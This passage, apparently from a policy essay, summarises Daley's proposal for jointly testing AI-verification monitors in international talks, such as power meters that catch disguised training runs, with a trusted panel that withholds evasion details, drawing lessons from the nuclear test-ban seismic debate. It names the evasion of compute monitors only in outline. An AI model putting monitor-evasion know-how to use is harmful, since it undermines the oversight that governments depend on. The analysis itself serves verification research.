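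Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on which methods of cheating to test, disclose who is paying for the work, have others repeat it, and publish the uncertainty in the results. A panel that both sides trust could handle sensitive tests and release its conclusions without explaining how to evade the monitors. Agreeing on the methods first makes it harder to choose assumptions that suit one's position. In the test-ban debate, both camps chose their assumptions about underground cavities this way. Daley also wants any new demand for access to rest on tested evidence.

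Suppose joint tests show that a power meter catches 85% of disguised training runs in a day. A government that wants to wreck the talks can no longer say the meter hardly works, but it can still say that 85% is too low because AI will be decisive. It then has to defend a claim about AI instead of using an engineering dispute as cover, and its rival can respond by offering stricter inspection in exchange for concessions.

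Joint testing could also make some of the other rules more practical. The results could be used to score forecasts, and could give both governments the same evidence before anyone compares their reports. A panel with its own test results would know something that neither government had told it, as Gates did in 1990. However, Daley warns that the panel's findings won't create shared confidence unless both sides trust how it handles their information and describes its results. The seismic experts had twenty years to earn that trust, and they worked within an existing arms control system.
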